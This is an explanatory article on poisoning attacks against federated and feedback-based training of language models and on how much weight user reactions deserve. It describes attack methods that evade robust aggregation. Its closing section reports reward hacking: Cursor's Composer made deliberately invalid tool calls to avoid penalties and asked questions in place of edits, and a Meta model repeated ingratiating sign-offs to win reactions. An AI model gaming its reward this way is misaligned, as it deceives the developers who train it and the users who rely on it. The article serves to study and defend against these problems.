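In *SoK*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested 15 attacks against 17 defences on two image-recognition tasks. The table gives averages for one of them, recognising handwritten digits. Some attacks are meant to ruin the model, while others are meant to plant a specific error, such as misreading any digit that carries a certain mark.

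| Rule | Accuracy under attacks meant to ruin the model | Success rate of attacks that plant an error |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 62.4% | 76.7% |
| Krum | 58.4% | 29.1% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 72.5% | 42.4% |
| Trimmed mean | 59.1% | 69.2% |
| Clipping | 77.9% | 75.6% |
| FoolsGold | 70.3% | 47.9% |
| FLTrust | 92.0% | 18.8% |

Clipping, which limits the size of each update, was among the better defences against sabotage but made almost no difference to planted errors. A tighter limit might have helped more, but it would have slowed learning. Poisoned user feedback usually resembles the planted errors, since the attacker wants the model to state a specific falsehood or write a specific kind of insecure code.

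FLTrust did best on both measures, but the server's trusted data came from the same distribution as the participants' data. A developer can get matching data much more easily for digits than for the tastes of millions of chatbot users, which the developer is still trying to learn.

All the defences did worse against sabotage when participants had different kinds of data. In that case, only FLTrust kept accuracy at about 80% across both tasks. The next best defences, including clipping, averaged about 66%.

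### Attacks built around the rules

An attacker who knows how the server combines updates will send something less conspicuous than −20. In A Little Is Enough, one attack that Zhang and colleagues describe, the attacker estimates the average and spread of the honest updates, then sends the average shifted by a small multiple of the spread. In the example, the attacker might send 0.9 every time. There are no grounds for rejecting that number under any rule, but the bias accumulates over many rounds.

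*Fall of Empires* describes a different attack, in which every attacker sends the same small negative multiple of the honest average. If honest updates are scattered widely enough, the attackers' identical updates are closer to their neighbours than any honest update is to its own, and Krum selects one of them. The paper assumes that attackers know the honest updates, which is rarely realistic.

Attackers can do harm with genuine updates. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) tested a "mimic" attack in which 5 of 25 participants copied one honest participant, so that participant's update was counted six times. When honest participants had different digits to learn from, accuracy was 92.7% with plain averaging, 64.3% with the median and 37.3% with Krum, so the median and Krum did worse than no defence. Centred clipping reached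 91.5%. FoolsGold would detect exact copies, but it would also reduce the weight of the honest participant who was copied.

More recent attacks adapt during training. *Stealth by Conformity* (2025) reports an attack that learns from signs of how the server treated its earlier updates, which raised attack success by an average of 47% against nine robust aggregation rules. In *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025), poisoned alignment data got past Multi-Krum and several other defences during the federated training of a language model.

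Sophisticated attacks can also fail. On small colour photographs, Zhang and colleagues found that the A Little Is Enough attack only reduced average accuracy from 71.2% to 70.1%, because its standard settings didn't suit the task, while sending random noise reduced it to 50.3%. *FLTrust* reports that its rule withstood adaptive attacks by a large fraction of participants, though it lists stronger attacks as future work.

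### Why some error always remains

The median and Krum are meant to pick out a typical participant, but there may not be one. If five honest people send −1, +1, −1, +1 and −1, the average is −0.2 but the median is −1. Karimireddy and colleagues found that the median cut accuracy from 98.8% to 80.4% in training with no attackers.

They proposed a partial remedy called bucketing, in which the server shuffles the updates, averages them in small groups and applies the robust rule to the group averages. With groups of two, accuracy using the median rose to 95.6% without attackers and from 64.3% to 78.6% under the mimic attack. However, *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) points out that each attacker may spoil a different group. If 5 of 25 participants (20%) are attackers, they could contaminate 5 of 13 groups (38%). In Zhang and colleagues' tests, bucketing with Krum had the lowest accuracy of any defence.

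Karimireddy and colleagues also proved that no rule can remove the problem entirely. Their proof compares two cases in which the server receives identical updates. Suppose 90 of 100 participants want a parameter to be 0 and the other 10 want it to be 10. If all 100 are honest, the best compromise is their average, 1. If the 10 are attackers pretending to have unusual data, the right answer is 0. The server must give the same answer in both cases, so it will be off by at least 0.5 in one of them.

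In general, for the worst case,

remaining error ≥ ¼ · α · ζ²

The error is the squared length of the gradient at the end of training, which would be zero for the best possible model. α is the attackers' share of participants. ζ² is an upper limit on how much honest participants differ, measured as the average squared distance between each honest participant's gradient and the average of those gradients. More computing power or longer training doesn't reduce this error.

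The bound does not apply when one model can satisfy every honest participant at once. Their gradients then all shrink towards zero as training proceeds, so an attacker who keeps sending large updates stands out. Karimireddy and colleagues showed that training can reach the true optimum in this case if there are few enough attackers. They argue that large neural networks can usually satisfy every honest participant.

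Whether one language model can suit all its users probably depends on how they differ. A large model can learn from one person's questions about tax and another's about gardening without conflict, but it can't satisfy two people who want opposite answers to the same request unless it can tell them apart.

### How many devices can an attacker control?

Researchers who study poisoning attacks on federated learning often assume that 20% to 50% of participants are malicious. Shejwalkar and colleagues, at the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Google, consider this unrealistic. Google's phone keyboard, Gboard, had about a billion installations, so an attacker would need to control 250 million phones to have 25% of them.

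One paper on federated learning distinguishes attackers who can only corrupt the data on a device from those who break into its software and send any update they like. It puts the realistic maximum at 0.1% of devices for corrupted data and 0.01% for arbitrary updates. For Gboard, 0.01% is 100,000 phones. At the paper's estimate of $25 per device, the phones would cost $2.5 million, and the attacker would then have to break into each one and keep the malicious software working.

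At these rates, even plain averaging worked fairly well in the simulations. On a photo-recognition task, corrupted data reduced accuracy from 86.6% to 85.1%, and arbitrary updates reduced it to 82.9%. On a task with shopping records, arbitrary updates reduced accuracy more, from 85.4% to 76.4%. With clipping, Multi-Krum or a trimmed mean, attacks by 1% of devices usually reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point. Clipping protected the model about as well as the rules that need more computation. Limiting how much data each device could contribute was also very effective against corrupted data.

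Averaging does well partly because the server picks only a few devices per round. If it picks 50 and 0.01% are malicious, about one round in 200 includes an attacker. But Shejwalkar and colleagues scored each run by the highest accuracy the model reached at any point, so a model that an attacker later ruined could still score well. This makes plain averaging look more robust than it is. It has no defence against a device that sends an enormous update, and if a product never stops training, its server would eventually pick such a device.

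The lower bound is consistent with these results because it is proportional to the attackers' share, which makes it 2,000 times smaller at 0.01% than at 20%. The disagreement is mainly about what share of attackers to plan for.

Recent work has mostly supported the view that standard tests exaggerate the danger. In *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) repeated well-known attacks with 1% to 10% malicious participants, random selection and unreliable connections. Several attacks that had looked strong either stopped working or damaged the model's ordinary performance enough to be noticed. Many attacks assume that the same attackers take part round after round. If the server picks a tenth of the participants at random each time, a given participant has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being picked five times in a row.

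Chen and colleagues also surveyed 14 federated learning platforms and found that only three offered a robust rule such as Krum. *XFED* (2026) agrees that successful attacks typically need about 20% of participants, but argues that malware could infect that many real devices, which would not need to coordinate.

These reassuring results are limited because Shejwalkar and colleagues assumed that the service had already dealt with fake accounts and studied only attacks that lower general accuracy. But clipping did little against planted errors in Zhang and colleagues' tests.

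### Federated training on preferences

Researchers have begun to use federated learning to train language models on preferences, keeping each person's or organisation's judgments on their own machines. *Distributed Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) adapts DPO so that each participant trains a model on its own comparisons. A server then averages the models, weighting each by how many comparisons the participant has.

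Early evidence suggests that federated learning is vulnerable to malicious participants but that some attackers are easy to spot. *Safe-FedLLM* (2026) found that a federated Llama model with 8 billion parameters became significantly less safe when 20% of participants were malicious. The malicious updates were clearly separable from the others, so the paper proposes filtering them out before averaging. *FedDetox* (2026) has each device screen its own data and replace examples that contain unsafe prompts. This protects against toxic data from honest participants, but an attacker who controls the device could turn the screening off.

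Sincere disagreement is a harder problem. Jiang, Liu and Sarkar (2026), in *Vision Paper*, compare a community that genuinely distrusts medical institutions with an attacker spreading medical misinformation. The preferences of the community and the attacker could produce indistinguishable updates, and the paper concludes that no existing method can tell them apart. It suggests using a few trusted participants to define a safe range for updates, much as FLTrust uses a trusted dataset, but acknowledges that this would make attacks harder, not prevent them.

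Other projects try not to force everyone into one model. In *Personalized Federated Direct Preference Optimization via LoRA Adapters*, Jiang and Sarkar (2026) give each participant a small private set of extra parameters, called an adapter, on top of a shared model. An attacker's private adapter can harm only the attacker, though the server still averages updates to the shared part. *Global Federated Learning Strategies for Building Efficient Personalized Models* (2026) describes FedBiscuit, which groups participants with similar preferences and trains a separate reward model for each group. The reward models then vote on which answer is better. A minority large enough to form a group gets its own vote, but other groups can outvote it.

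### What a developer with central feedback can copy

Most chatbot developers collect feedback on their own servers, so they can read each vote and compute its effect themselves. This gives them an advantage over a federated server, because an attacker can't send them an arbitrary update and can cause only the changes that training on a real vote would produce. Shejwalkar and colleagues' results for corrupted data are therefore a better guide for these developers than the results for arbitrary updates. Some federated platforms also encrypt individual updates so that the server sees only the total, which rules out any method that compares participants.

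Clipping per user is easy to transfer. The developer averages the gradients from all of one user's feedback, clips that average and then combines the users:

g = (1/n) · Σᵤ clip(gᵤ)

gᵤ is the average gradient over user u's votes, and n is the number of users. Averaging first gives every account the same total weight, and clipping then limits the effect of an unusually influential vote. If 10,000 users contribute to an update, no account can supply more than 1/10,000 of the maximum possible push.

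User-level differential privacy turns this limit into a formal guarantee. The developer adds random noise to the clipped total, so that the finished model would be almost as likely to turn out the same way without any given person. *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2024) defines the comparison as one between two datasets that differ by everything a single user contributed. For any possible outcome of training,

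P(outcome with the user) ≤ e^ε · P(outcome without the user) + δ

A smaller ε means stronger protection, and δ is a tiny allowance for failure. The inequality is meant to protect privacy, but it also limits poisoning. Suppose training without the attacker has a 1% chance of producing a model that prefers a certain falsehood. With ε at 0.1 and ignoring δ, one account can raise this chance to at most 1.1%. The guarantee weakens quickly when accounts work together, because k accounts multiply the exponent by k. Ten accounts could raise the chance to 2.7%, and 40 could raise it to 55%.

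Noise that prevents any single person from noticeably changing the model also prevents the one user who reports a real mistake from doing so. Jiang and colleagues expect this to do more harm in preference training than in ordinary training, because early on the difference between two answers may be too weak to stand out from the noise.

### What does not carry over

Federated learning usually assumes each participant has enough data to produce a meaningful update. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider 50 to 1,000 examples per device realistic, but chatbot users usually give far less explicit feedback. *Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences* (2026) notes that each participant sees only a fragment of what people want, even in federated preference training.

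With so little data per person, honest updates barely resemble each other, and rules that favor typical updates discard most of what users teach. Suppose 1,000 users each cast one vote. Thirty of the votes concern the same programming library and push a certain parameter by 1, while the other 970 leave it almost unchanged. The average is 0.03, and clipping each vote at 1 doesn't change it. The median is about 0, and so is a trimmed mean that drops 5% at each end. The median and trimmed mean therefore erase a useful lesson if the 30 votes are honest and stop an attack if they are malicious, while clipping preserves the votes' effect in either case.

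The usual ways to reduce noise don't help much either. Karimireddy and colleagues average each participant's updates over time, but someone who votes once has no earlier updates to average. The developer could pool users into groups of 100 and compare the groups, but if 1% of accounts were fake, 63% of the groups would contain at least one. A single vote could shift its group's average only slightly, though.

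Accounts are also much cheaper than devices. At US phone-verification prices, 10,000 accounts would cost about $2,600, while 10,000 phones at $25 each would cost $250,000. On a service with a million users, those accounts would make up about 1% of the total, ten times the share of corrupted data that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic.

An attacker's share of the feedback can be much higher still on an obscure topic. If 50 honest people give feedback on it, the attacker could match them with 50 accounts for about $13. The median, the trimmed mean and Krum rely on an honest majority, which the votes on that topic would then lack.

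## When is honest feedback still not worth learning from?

A developer can have good reason to trust a user and still ignore some of their reactions. Honest users thank a chatbot for trying, move on without comment, or praise work they had no way to check. In simulations, small models that learned from a handful of such reactions stopped working. But ignoring all feedback would be a mistake, because users also provide information that models can't infer on their own. The weight of a reaction should depend on who gave it, the subject, and what that person could observe, and it should be zero when the reaction is unclear.

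### What follow-up messages contain

Most follow-up messages give no verdict on the previous answer. In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify 10,000 of them from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with chatbots. The model classified 82% as expressing no opinion, 17% as negative and 1% as positive. The proportions depend on what counts as feedback. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) also counted rephrased requests and requests for clarification. They labelled 109 conversations by hand and found feedback in more than half of the later user messages.

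Some clear reactions would teach a model the wrong thing. Liu and colleagues found that prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average, partly because some users praised the model for answering requests it should have refused. Peng and colleagues found that users also complained about correct refusals. They identified 572 such complaints, about 0.3% of their 186,000 training examples, and corrected the labels. With the corrected labels, their smaller reward model preferred a proper refusal to a harmful answer 90.4% of the time, up from 28.5%. However, its accuracy fell from 97% to 72% at recognising when a harmless request deserved an answer.

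Attempts to train on such messages have had mixed results. Peng and colleagues discarded the messages that remained unclear and trained a reward model on the rest. It beat all eight conventional reward models on a test designed to catch models that favour superficial style, but lost to seven of them on RewardBench, another common benchmark. Liu and colleagues trained two small models to favour answers that users had praised over those they had criticised. With feedback from WildChat, one model improved substantially, while the other barely changed on one benchmark and got slightly worse on another.

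### What users know that a model doesn't

Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that feedback looks less useful than it is because language models are bad at judging the results. They had a model plant an error, such as a reversed condition or a missing step, in answers to 500 difficult questions. It did this in four ways, producing 2,000 faulty answers. A large model and a small one then revised every answer twice, once with simulated user feedback explaining the error and once without. The researchers repeated the test on 1,000 examples of feedback from real conversations. The table shows the share of revisions that fixed the problem.

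| | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors, large model | 86% | 96% |
| Planted errors, small model | 49% | 81% |
| Real conversations, large model | 70% | 89% |
| Real conversations, small model | 26% | 53% |

Telling the small model only that its answer was wrong raised its success rate on planted errors by about 10 percentage points, roughly a third of the gain from a full explanation. A thumbs-down can therefore be useful without a comment.

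For some problems from real conversations, only the revision with feedback worked. A strong language model preferred that revision in just 34% of these cases for the large model and 54% for the small one. In a separate test on planted errors, the large model judged correctly 88% of the time when it could fix the error alone, but 72% of the time when it could fix the error only with feedback. A model that can't find an error is apparently also worse at recognising the correction.

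The results for real conversations are less certain than those for planted errors. The language model that checked whether a revision had fixed the problem agreed well with human reviewers on planted errors, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.81 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance-level agreement), but kappa was only 0.24 on real conversations. Don-Yehiya and colleagues also didn't train any models on the feedback, so they have shown only that it can improve a particular answer, which is easier than improving a model.

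Useful feedback may also apply only to the person who gave it. Someone who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan has given clear, honest and well-informed feedback, but most people who ask for pasta don't want a vegan recipe. A language model judged that 48% of the real feedback should apply to everyone who asked the same question, and a human reviewer agreed with 86% of a sample of its verdicts. The rest could help personalise answers, but should have little or no weight in training a shared model.

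### Learning every night from the day's work

*Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) tested what happens when a model keeps learning from its users' reactions. The study used two small Qwen3 models, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters. Each day, a model attempted 30 tasks for simulated users. A judge chose which attempts were good enough to learn from, and the model trained on those overnight. There were 127 runs, some lasting a simulated year.

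Most runs used the smaller model in WebShop, a simulated online shop where the model has to find and buy a product that fits a request. Its score, out of 100, measures how well its purchases fit 50 requests kept out of training. Kongsilp first compared four judges, and a version that never learned, with a user who reacted plainly to the result:

| What decided which attempts to learn from | Average score after 14 days |
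|---|---|
| The true outcome | 63 |
| The user's stated verdict, read without error | 42 |
| The model's own review of its work | 27 |
| The model's own review, including the user's words | 23 |
| Nothing (no learning) | 14 |

Using the true outcome as the judge gives an upper bound, because a deployed system usually wouldn't know it. Models that judged themselves improved quickly and then got worse. In five runs of a year each, where the model could also read the user's words, the average score peaked at 52 around day 6, fell back to its starting level of 15 by day 14 and ended at 5. Redesigning the adapter that stored what the model learned didn't prevent the decline. The comparison isn't fully controlled, because with every judge except the true outcome, the model got a second try at failed tasks and could learn from successful retries.

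In each of five runs, the user's stated verdict supplied at most seven lessons over two weeks, and none of them were failures. Three runs reached scores of 54 to 61, while the other two stayed between 14 and 19. A few correct lessons were sometimes enough because the model mainly had to learn to finish a purchase. It bought something on 19% of the test tasks before training, and on 99% after two weeks of learning from true outcomes.

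### When thanks look like approval

Kongsilp also built a separate judge, a small language model that is given the user's request and reaction but not the work. The judge stays fixed throughout the run, so the model in training can't influence it. He tested the second version of the judge with more realistic simulated users, who might complain politely, give up or move on without commenting.

Three of the five runs fell to scores between 0 and 3 after the first night. In each of these runs, the reader had mistaken one to three conversations for successes when the shopper had politely given up. In one case, a shopper asked for men's loafers and the model bought nothing. The shopper wrote "thank you so much for trying to help me" and left, and the reader gave this its top score with 92% confidence. The other two runs reached 55 and 57, close to the upper bound of 62.

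The third version first checks whether the reaction is a clear verdict on the result. If it isn't, the reader abstains and the model learns nothing from that attempt. On 2,622 recorded reactions, this cut the share of give-ups and polite complaints that the reader misread as success from 15.8% to 1.0%. It also lowered the share of plain acceptances that the reader recognised from 70% to 59%. The test somewhat favoured the new version, because Kongsilp wrote its instructions after seeing the earlier failure and included an almost identical give-up as an example.

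With this reader, four of five runs scored between 53 and 60 after two weeks, compared with 63 when the true outcome was the judge. The fifth collapsed after learning from a single give-up on the first night. The four successful runs fell to between 9 and 22 by day 60, though at most 10% of their lessons were failures. They were learning from only about two attempts a day, compared with 20 or 21 under the true-outcome judge. Having so few lessons may have caused the decline, but runs in an earlier experiment had held their gains for two weeks with even fewer. Kongsilp suggests testing this by limiting the true-outcome judge to two lessons a day.

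Among the 97 two-week WebShop runs that learned anything, those with a larger share of failures among their lessons tended to finish with lower scores. The rank correlation was −0.81, where −1 would mean that a larger share always went with a lower score. Excluding the runs judged by true outcomes weakens the correlation to −0.61. Kongsilp points out that it is also partly circular, because a collapsed model can produce only failures to learn from.

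The first night is better evidence of cause, since every model started at about the same level. Of 20 runs that used one of the readers, seven learned from a failure that night, and six of those ended with scores of 3 or less. Twelve of the other 13 ended at 28 or higher, and the remaining one never learned anything. Early mistakes do so much damage partly because there are few other lessons to offset them. A service that trains on thousands of reactions at a time would be less vulnerable to one misread message, but no less vulnerable to misreading polite messages as a group.

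### When users can't see whether the task was done

Reading reactions more accurately doesn't help if the user doesn't know what happened. Kongsilp tested this with τ²-bench, a simulated customer-service job in which the model changes flight bookings and shop orders. The customer, played by Google's Gemini 3 Flash, sees the conversation but not the database where the changes take effect. One customer asked the model to cancel all their flights, then thanked it warmly even though it had not completed the cancellation.

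The reader generally interpreted the customers correctly, but only 89 of the 444 conversations it accepted had succeeded. In the other 80%, customers had thanked the model even though it had failed. After 30 days, the larger model's success rate across all the test tasks had fallen from 23% to 4%.

Models that learned only from true successes also got worse overall, so misplaced thanks does not explain all of this decline. The larger model fell from 23% to 13% even with true outcomes, perhaps because about three quarters of the models' lessons came from airline tasks. The judges differed most clearly on those tasks, where the larger model improved from 28% to 35% when it learned from true outcomes but fell from 25% to 2% when it learned from customers' thanks. The smaller model did no worse with thanks than with true outcomes. Each combination of model and judge had only three runs, and there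 were no runs without learning for comparison.

Kongsilp simulated all his users and used small models, so the percentages may not carry over to commercial chatbots. But experiments with real people have found the same basic problem. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) had 200 participants use a shopping chatbot to choose between products whose features they couldn't see. They compared a model trained on simulated customers' immediate reactions with one trained on the customers' reactions after they learned how the purchase turned out.

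| | Trained on immediate reactions | Trained on reactions after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Participants' rating before seeing the outcome (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Participants' rating after seeing the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regretted their decision | 64% | 23% |

The immediate ratings did not show which chatbot served people better. Liang and colleagues therefore propose showing raters a simulated outcome before they give a rating. A live product could sometimes wait for the real outcome, for example by asking users about a recommended laptop a month after they buy it.

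People don't necessarily notice a chatbot's mistakes as they use it more. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had students discuss five reasoning questions with an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4.5. In the first four conversations, the assistant always argued for the right answer with one group of students and always for the wrong answer with another. On the fifth question, it persuaded 90% of the first group and 89% of the second. Among separate students who saw the correct answer after each conversation, it persuaded 95% of those for whom it had always been right and 61% of those for whom it had always been wrong.

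The students' opinions of the assistant followed a similar pattern. Those who saw the answers rated their willingness to follow its advice at 4.1 out of 7 if it had always been right and 2.5 if it had always been wrong. Without the answers, the ratings were 4.5 and 3.9, a difference that could be due to chance. The students did show some ability to tell when the assistant was wrong, however. In their first conversation, about a question they felt confident on, it changed their minds 84% of the time when it was right and 57% when it was wrong.

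*When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) gives a theoretical model of what a rater believes after seeing only part of what an AI system did. A rater can report that belief honestly and still reward a failure.

### How much one reaction is worth

The log-odds rule for weighting raters can be extended to individual reactions:

w = ln( P(reaction | good answer) / P(reaction | bad answer) )

Both probabilities depend on the person, the subject and what the person could check. A positive w is evidence that the answer was good, and a negative w that it was bad. If the reaction is equally likely whether the answer was good or bad, w is zero and the model should learn nothing from it.

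Kongsilp's customer-service test shows how much the subject can matter. Before any training, the reader detected approval after 50% of successful retail conversations and 6% of failed ones, which gives a weight of 2.12. For airline conversations, the figures were 6% and 30%, so the weight is −1.61 and approval was a sign of failure. This may be partly because some airline requests should have been refused. With only 34 approvals, these estimates are rough, and a developer would be safer setting the airline weight to zero than reversing the customers' verdicts.

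Even a high weight may not justify learning from a reaction if the model usually fails. On its first retail test, the larger model succeeded 11% of the time. Approval with a weight of 2.12 multiplies the odds of success by about 8. That raises the chance that a conversation succeeded from 11% to 51%, so nearly half of the approved conversations would still be failures.

Now consider a programmer who tests code carefully but knows little about medicine. The numbers are invented:

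| What the programmer approves | Approval if the answer is good | Approval if it is bad | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code she has run and tested | 90% | 10% | 2.20 |
| Code she has not run | 90% | 90% | 0 |
| A medical explanation | 80% | 80% | 0 |

Suppose 80% of a user's votes are on tested code and 20% are on medicine, and the model is right equally often on both. A system that gave her a single weight would calculate that she approves 88% of good answers and 24% of bad ones, and set her weight at 1.30. It would then give too little weight to her approval of code, and treat her approval of a medical answer as if it nearly quadrupled the odds that the answer was right.

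The worth of a user's feedback depends as much on what she could observe as on the subject. If she runs only a quarter of the code she votes on and the developer can't tell which quarter, she approves 70% of the bad code, and the weight of her approval on code drops from 2.20 to 0.25. If the editor recorded whether she had run the code before voting, the developer could restore the full weight to her votes on code she ran.

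Approvals and complaints also need separate weights. If a polite person approves 95% of good answers and 50% of bad ones, their approval has a weight of only 0.64, but their complaint has a weight of −2.30. The developer shouldn't discount that person's complaints just because their approvals are weak evidence.

Few people give enough feedback for a developer to estimate all these probabilities separately. A practical system could start with averages across all users for each subject and kind of reaction, then adjust them for individuals as evidence accumulates. If doctors identified 200 good and 200 bad medical answers that different users had voted on, the developer could measure the difference between their approval rates to within about 8 percentage points.

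Some subjects need this check more urgently than others. *Who's in Charge?* examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that the assistant might distort users' beliefs, values or actions. It found a moderate or severe risk in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and 5% of those about health, but in fewer than 1% of those about software development. Users tend to rate the risky conversations favourably, so a developer with limited expert time could start by checking favourable ratings of conversations about relationships and health.

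## How do users, and the model itself, exploit the weighting rule?

Users can gain influence by exaggerating their real preferences. Some rules remove the incentive to exaggerate, but they can serve people badly or require far more data than a live product collects. The model in training also adapts to the rule. It can learn to trigger whatever makes the developer discard its failures, and to win approval from the users who give it most easily. Keeping the rule secret may slow dishonest users, but it doesn't stop the model, which learns the rule's effects from its own scores.

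### Why sincere users exaggerate

Suppose five users say how detailed a chatbot's answers should be, on a scale from 0 to 10, and the developer uses the average. They want 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8, so honest reports average 6. If the user who wants 8 reports 10 instead, the average rises to 6.4, which is closer to what they want. This user isn't trying to damage the model, and a report of 10 doesn't look false.

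The others can do the same. If all five exaggerate as far as it helps them, the two who want less detail report 0 and the other three report 10. The average happens to stay at 6, but the developer would now think that users want opposite extremes.

With the median, the result is 6 whether the last user reports 8 or 10. A report below 6 would only pull the median further from 8. As long as people prefer results closer to their own ideal, nobody can gain by lying. But the median ignores how far people are from the result. If the five users wanted 6, 6, 6, 10 and 10, the median would be 6, while the average would be 7.6.

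### The price of making honesty the best policy

A language model has many qualities to adjust at once, which makes the problem much harder. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, call a training method strategyproof if, for every rater i and whatever the other raters report,

E[Jᵢ(honest reports)] ≥ E[Jᵢ(any other reports)]

Jᵢ measures how good the trained model is by rater i's own standards, and E is the expected value. A method is ε-strategyproof if a rater can gain at most ε by lying.

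Two existing methods for learning from people with different preferences failed this test. With one, a single dishonest rater could in the worst case make the trained model almost worthless by pretending to care strongly about a feature that mattered to nobody.

Removing the incentive to lie can also make the average rater much less satisfied. With k raters, any strategyproof method achieves, in the worst case, at most 1/k of the best possible average satisfaction. That is 20% with five raters and 0.1% with 1,000. The proof treats training as an election and applies a classic theorem about voting. A strategyproof rule must either always follow one fixed voter or always choose between the same two options, and either can leave nearly everyone dissatisfied. The median in the five-user example avoids this because all the wishes lie on a single scale.

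Kleine Buening and colleagues therefore add assumptions that make a median workable, and propose an algorithm called Pessimistic Median of MLEs. An MLE, or maximum likelihood estimate, is the set of preferences that best explains a person's choices. The algorithm has four steps:

1. Estimate how much each rater values each feature of an answer, using only that rater's comparisons.
2. Put a margin of error around each estimate.
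3. Take the median across raters for each feature, and collect all the medians that the margins of error allow.
4. Choose the model that does best under the least favourable of these medians.

Lying can still help a little, because errors in the estimates can shift the median. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the guarantees are

gain from lying ≤ κ · √(d/n)

loss of quality ≤ √(d/k) + κ* · k · √(d/n)

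Here d is the number of features and n is the number of comparisons per rater. κ and κ* are larger when a rater's comparisons leave more of the model's possible behaviour untested. With ten features and κ at 1, the limit on the gain from lying falls to 0.1 only after 1,000 comparisons per rater. Adding raters reduces the first part of the quality loss but increases the second. If the number of raters doubles, each must supply four times as many comparisons to keep the second part from growing.

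Live products are far from meeting these conditions. At the rate Han and colleagues found at Meta, a user would have to receive about a million messages to leave 1,000 heart reactions. The theory also assumes that the developer knows the relevant features, that people's preferences are a weighted sum of them, and that the model can change each feature independently. Unlike raters, who judge a fixed set of examples, chatbot users write their own prompts and so choose what they judge.

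### Asking which side people prefer, but not how strongly

The 1/k limit describes the worst case, and real preferences may be easier to reconcile. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) studies two families of strategyproof rule. Voting by issues treats each request to the model as a separate question and counts only which answer each person prefers. A random dictatorship picks a random person for each request and gives the answer that person would want. A single model whose answers vary in suitable proportions can give everyone essentially the same expected benefit as this lottery, so the developer doesn't need to run one.

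A random dictatorship can still serve people badly. If a small group cares intensely about something and most others have a weak preference the other way, the weak preference usually wins, with no limit on the share of the possible benefit that is lost. But the researchers found little of this in four sets of real choices, about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers, and the random dictatorship lost only a limited share of the best achievable benefit on each. The chatbot data covered 2,387 people, and the analysis reduced the answers to 15 features.

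Ordinary RLHF is also strategyproof under ideal conditions. If everyone always chooses the answer they prefer, and each person supplies a fixed share of the votes, pooling the votes has the same effect as picking a voter at random. In Kleine Buening and colleagues' model, people choose with some randomness, so a rater can exaggerate a preference by choosing more consistently than they honestly would. A thumbs button therefore leaves less room for exaggeration than a ten-point scale. But users can still press it more often, so the developer also needs to cap each account's influence.

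Wojtowicz and colleagues show that honesty remains the best policy under a random dictatorship even if some people have more weight than others and nobody knows the weights. This requires that a person's weight not depend on their own reports. A weight based on a paid subscription meets this condition, but reliability scores and reputations don't, because the developer calculates them from the person's votes.

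### Paying for accurate forecasts with influence

A weight that depends on a person's reports can still encourage honesty if it rewards accuracy in the right way. Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, have raters state the probability that the first of two answers is better. The system averages these probabilities using the raters' weights and trains the model on the result. It later learns from customers which answer they really preferred, and updates each rater's weight with a version of the multiplicative weights method:

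w ← w · (1 − α · average of (report − outcome)²)

The outcome is 1 if customers preferred the first answer and 0 if they preferred the second, and α sets how fast the weights change. Suppose a rater believes, correctly, that the first answer has a 70% chance of being preferred. An honest report of 0.7 has an expected squared error of 0.21, while exaggerating to 1 raises it to 0.30. For five raters and 100 rounds, the paper's formula sets α at about 0.12. With one such question per round, an honest rater would end with about three times the expected weight of a rater who always exaggerates.

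Over many rounds, the system's average error approaches that of the best individual rater, which may never happen with a plain average or a median. The median also doesn't encourage honesty in this setting, because these raters want to be influential, whatever the result. Each tries to report the number the system will use, so they can all settle on the same number regardless of what they believe.

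That assumption is the weak point for live products. Users who care about what the model does, rather than about influence for its own sake, could report accurately until they had enough weight to push for what they wanted. The method also requires every rater to judge every pair, and it relies on customers to reveal the outcome, although they may be mistaken or strategic too. Hao and Duan tested it only on randomly generated preferences and outcomes. Cai and Li point out that research on raters' incentives usually assumes that raters are contracted professionals, whereas a developer can't rely on contracts or entry tests with anonymous users.

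### How Composer avoided bad scores

Jackson and colleagues report that Composer has exploited its reward rules twice. In one case, the exploit involved the tool calls Composer makes to read files or run commands, which are sometimes invalid. Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid calls from training, so Composer received no penalty for them. It then learned to make invalid calls deliberately on tasks where it was likely to fail.

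Some invented scores show why Composer could benefit from making a broken call. Suppose a success scores +1, a failure −1, and an attempt discarded because of a broken call 0. If Composer succeeds with probability p, a real attempt has an expected score of 2p − 1, so a broken call is better whenever p is below one half. Cursor fixed the problem by including broken calls as negative examples. If a broken call also scores −1, a real attempt is never worse.

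Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions when an edit was risky. Part of its reward came from the edits it made, and it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. Questions are useful when an instruction is ambiguous, but nothing in the rule stopped them from replacing edits, and the share of responses with edits fell sharply. Cursor's engineers noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward function, but they haven't published the new formula.

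Meta found the opposite problem with its users' thumbs votes. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) reports that people often gave no reaction to an early clarifying question and pressed thumbs-up on the final answer, so reward models trained on these votes scored long answers above clarifying questions. People also tended to vote at the end of a conversation, when thanks and goodbyes are common. When Han and colleagues optimised too strongly for heart reactions, their model exploited a similar habit and began to repeat closing lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" Meta decided not to train directly on its predictions of user reactions, and used them only as an extra score for ranking candidate answers.

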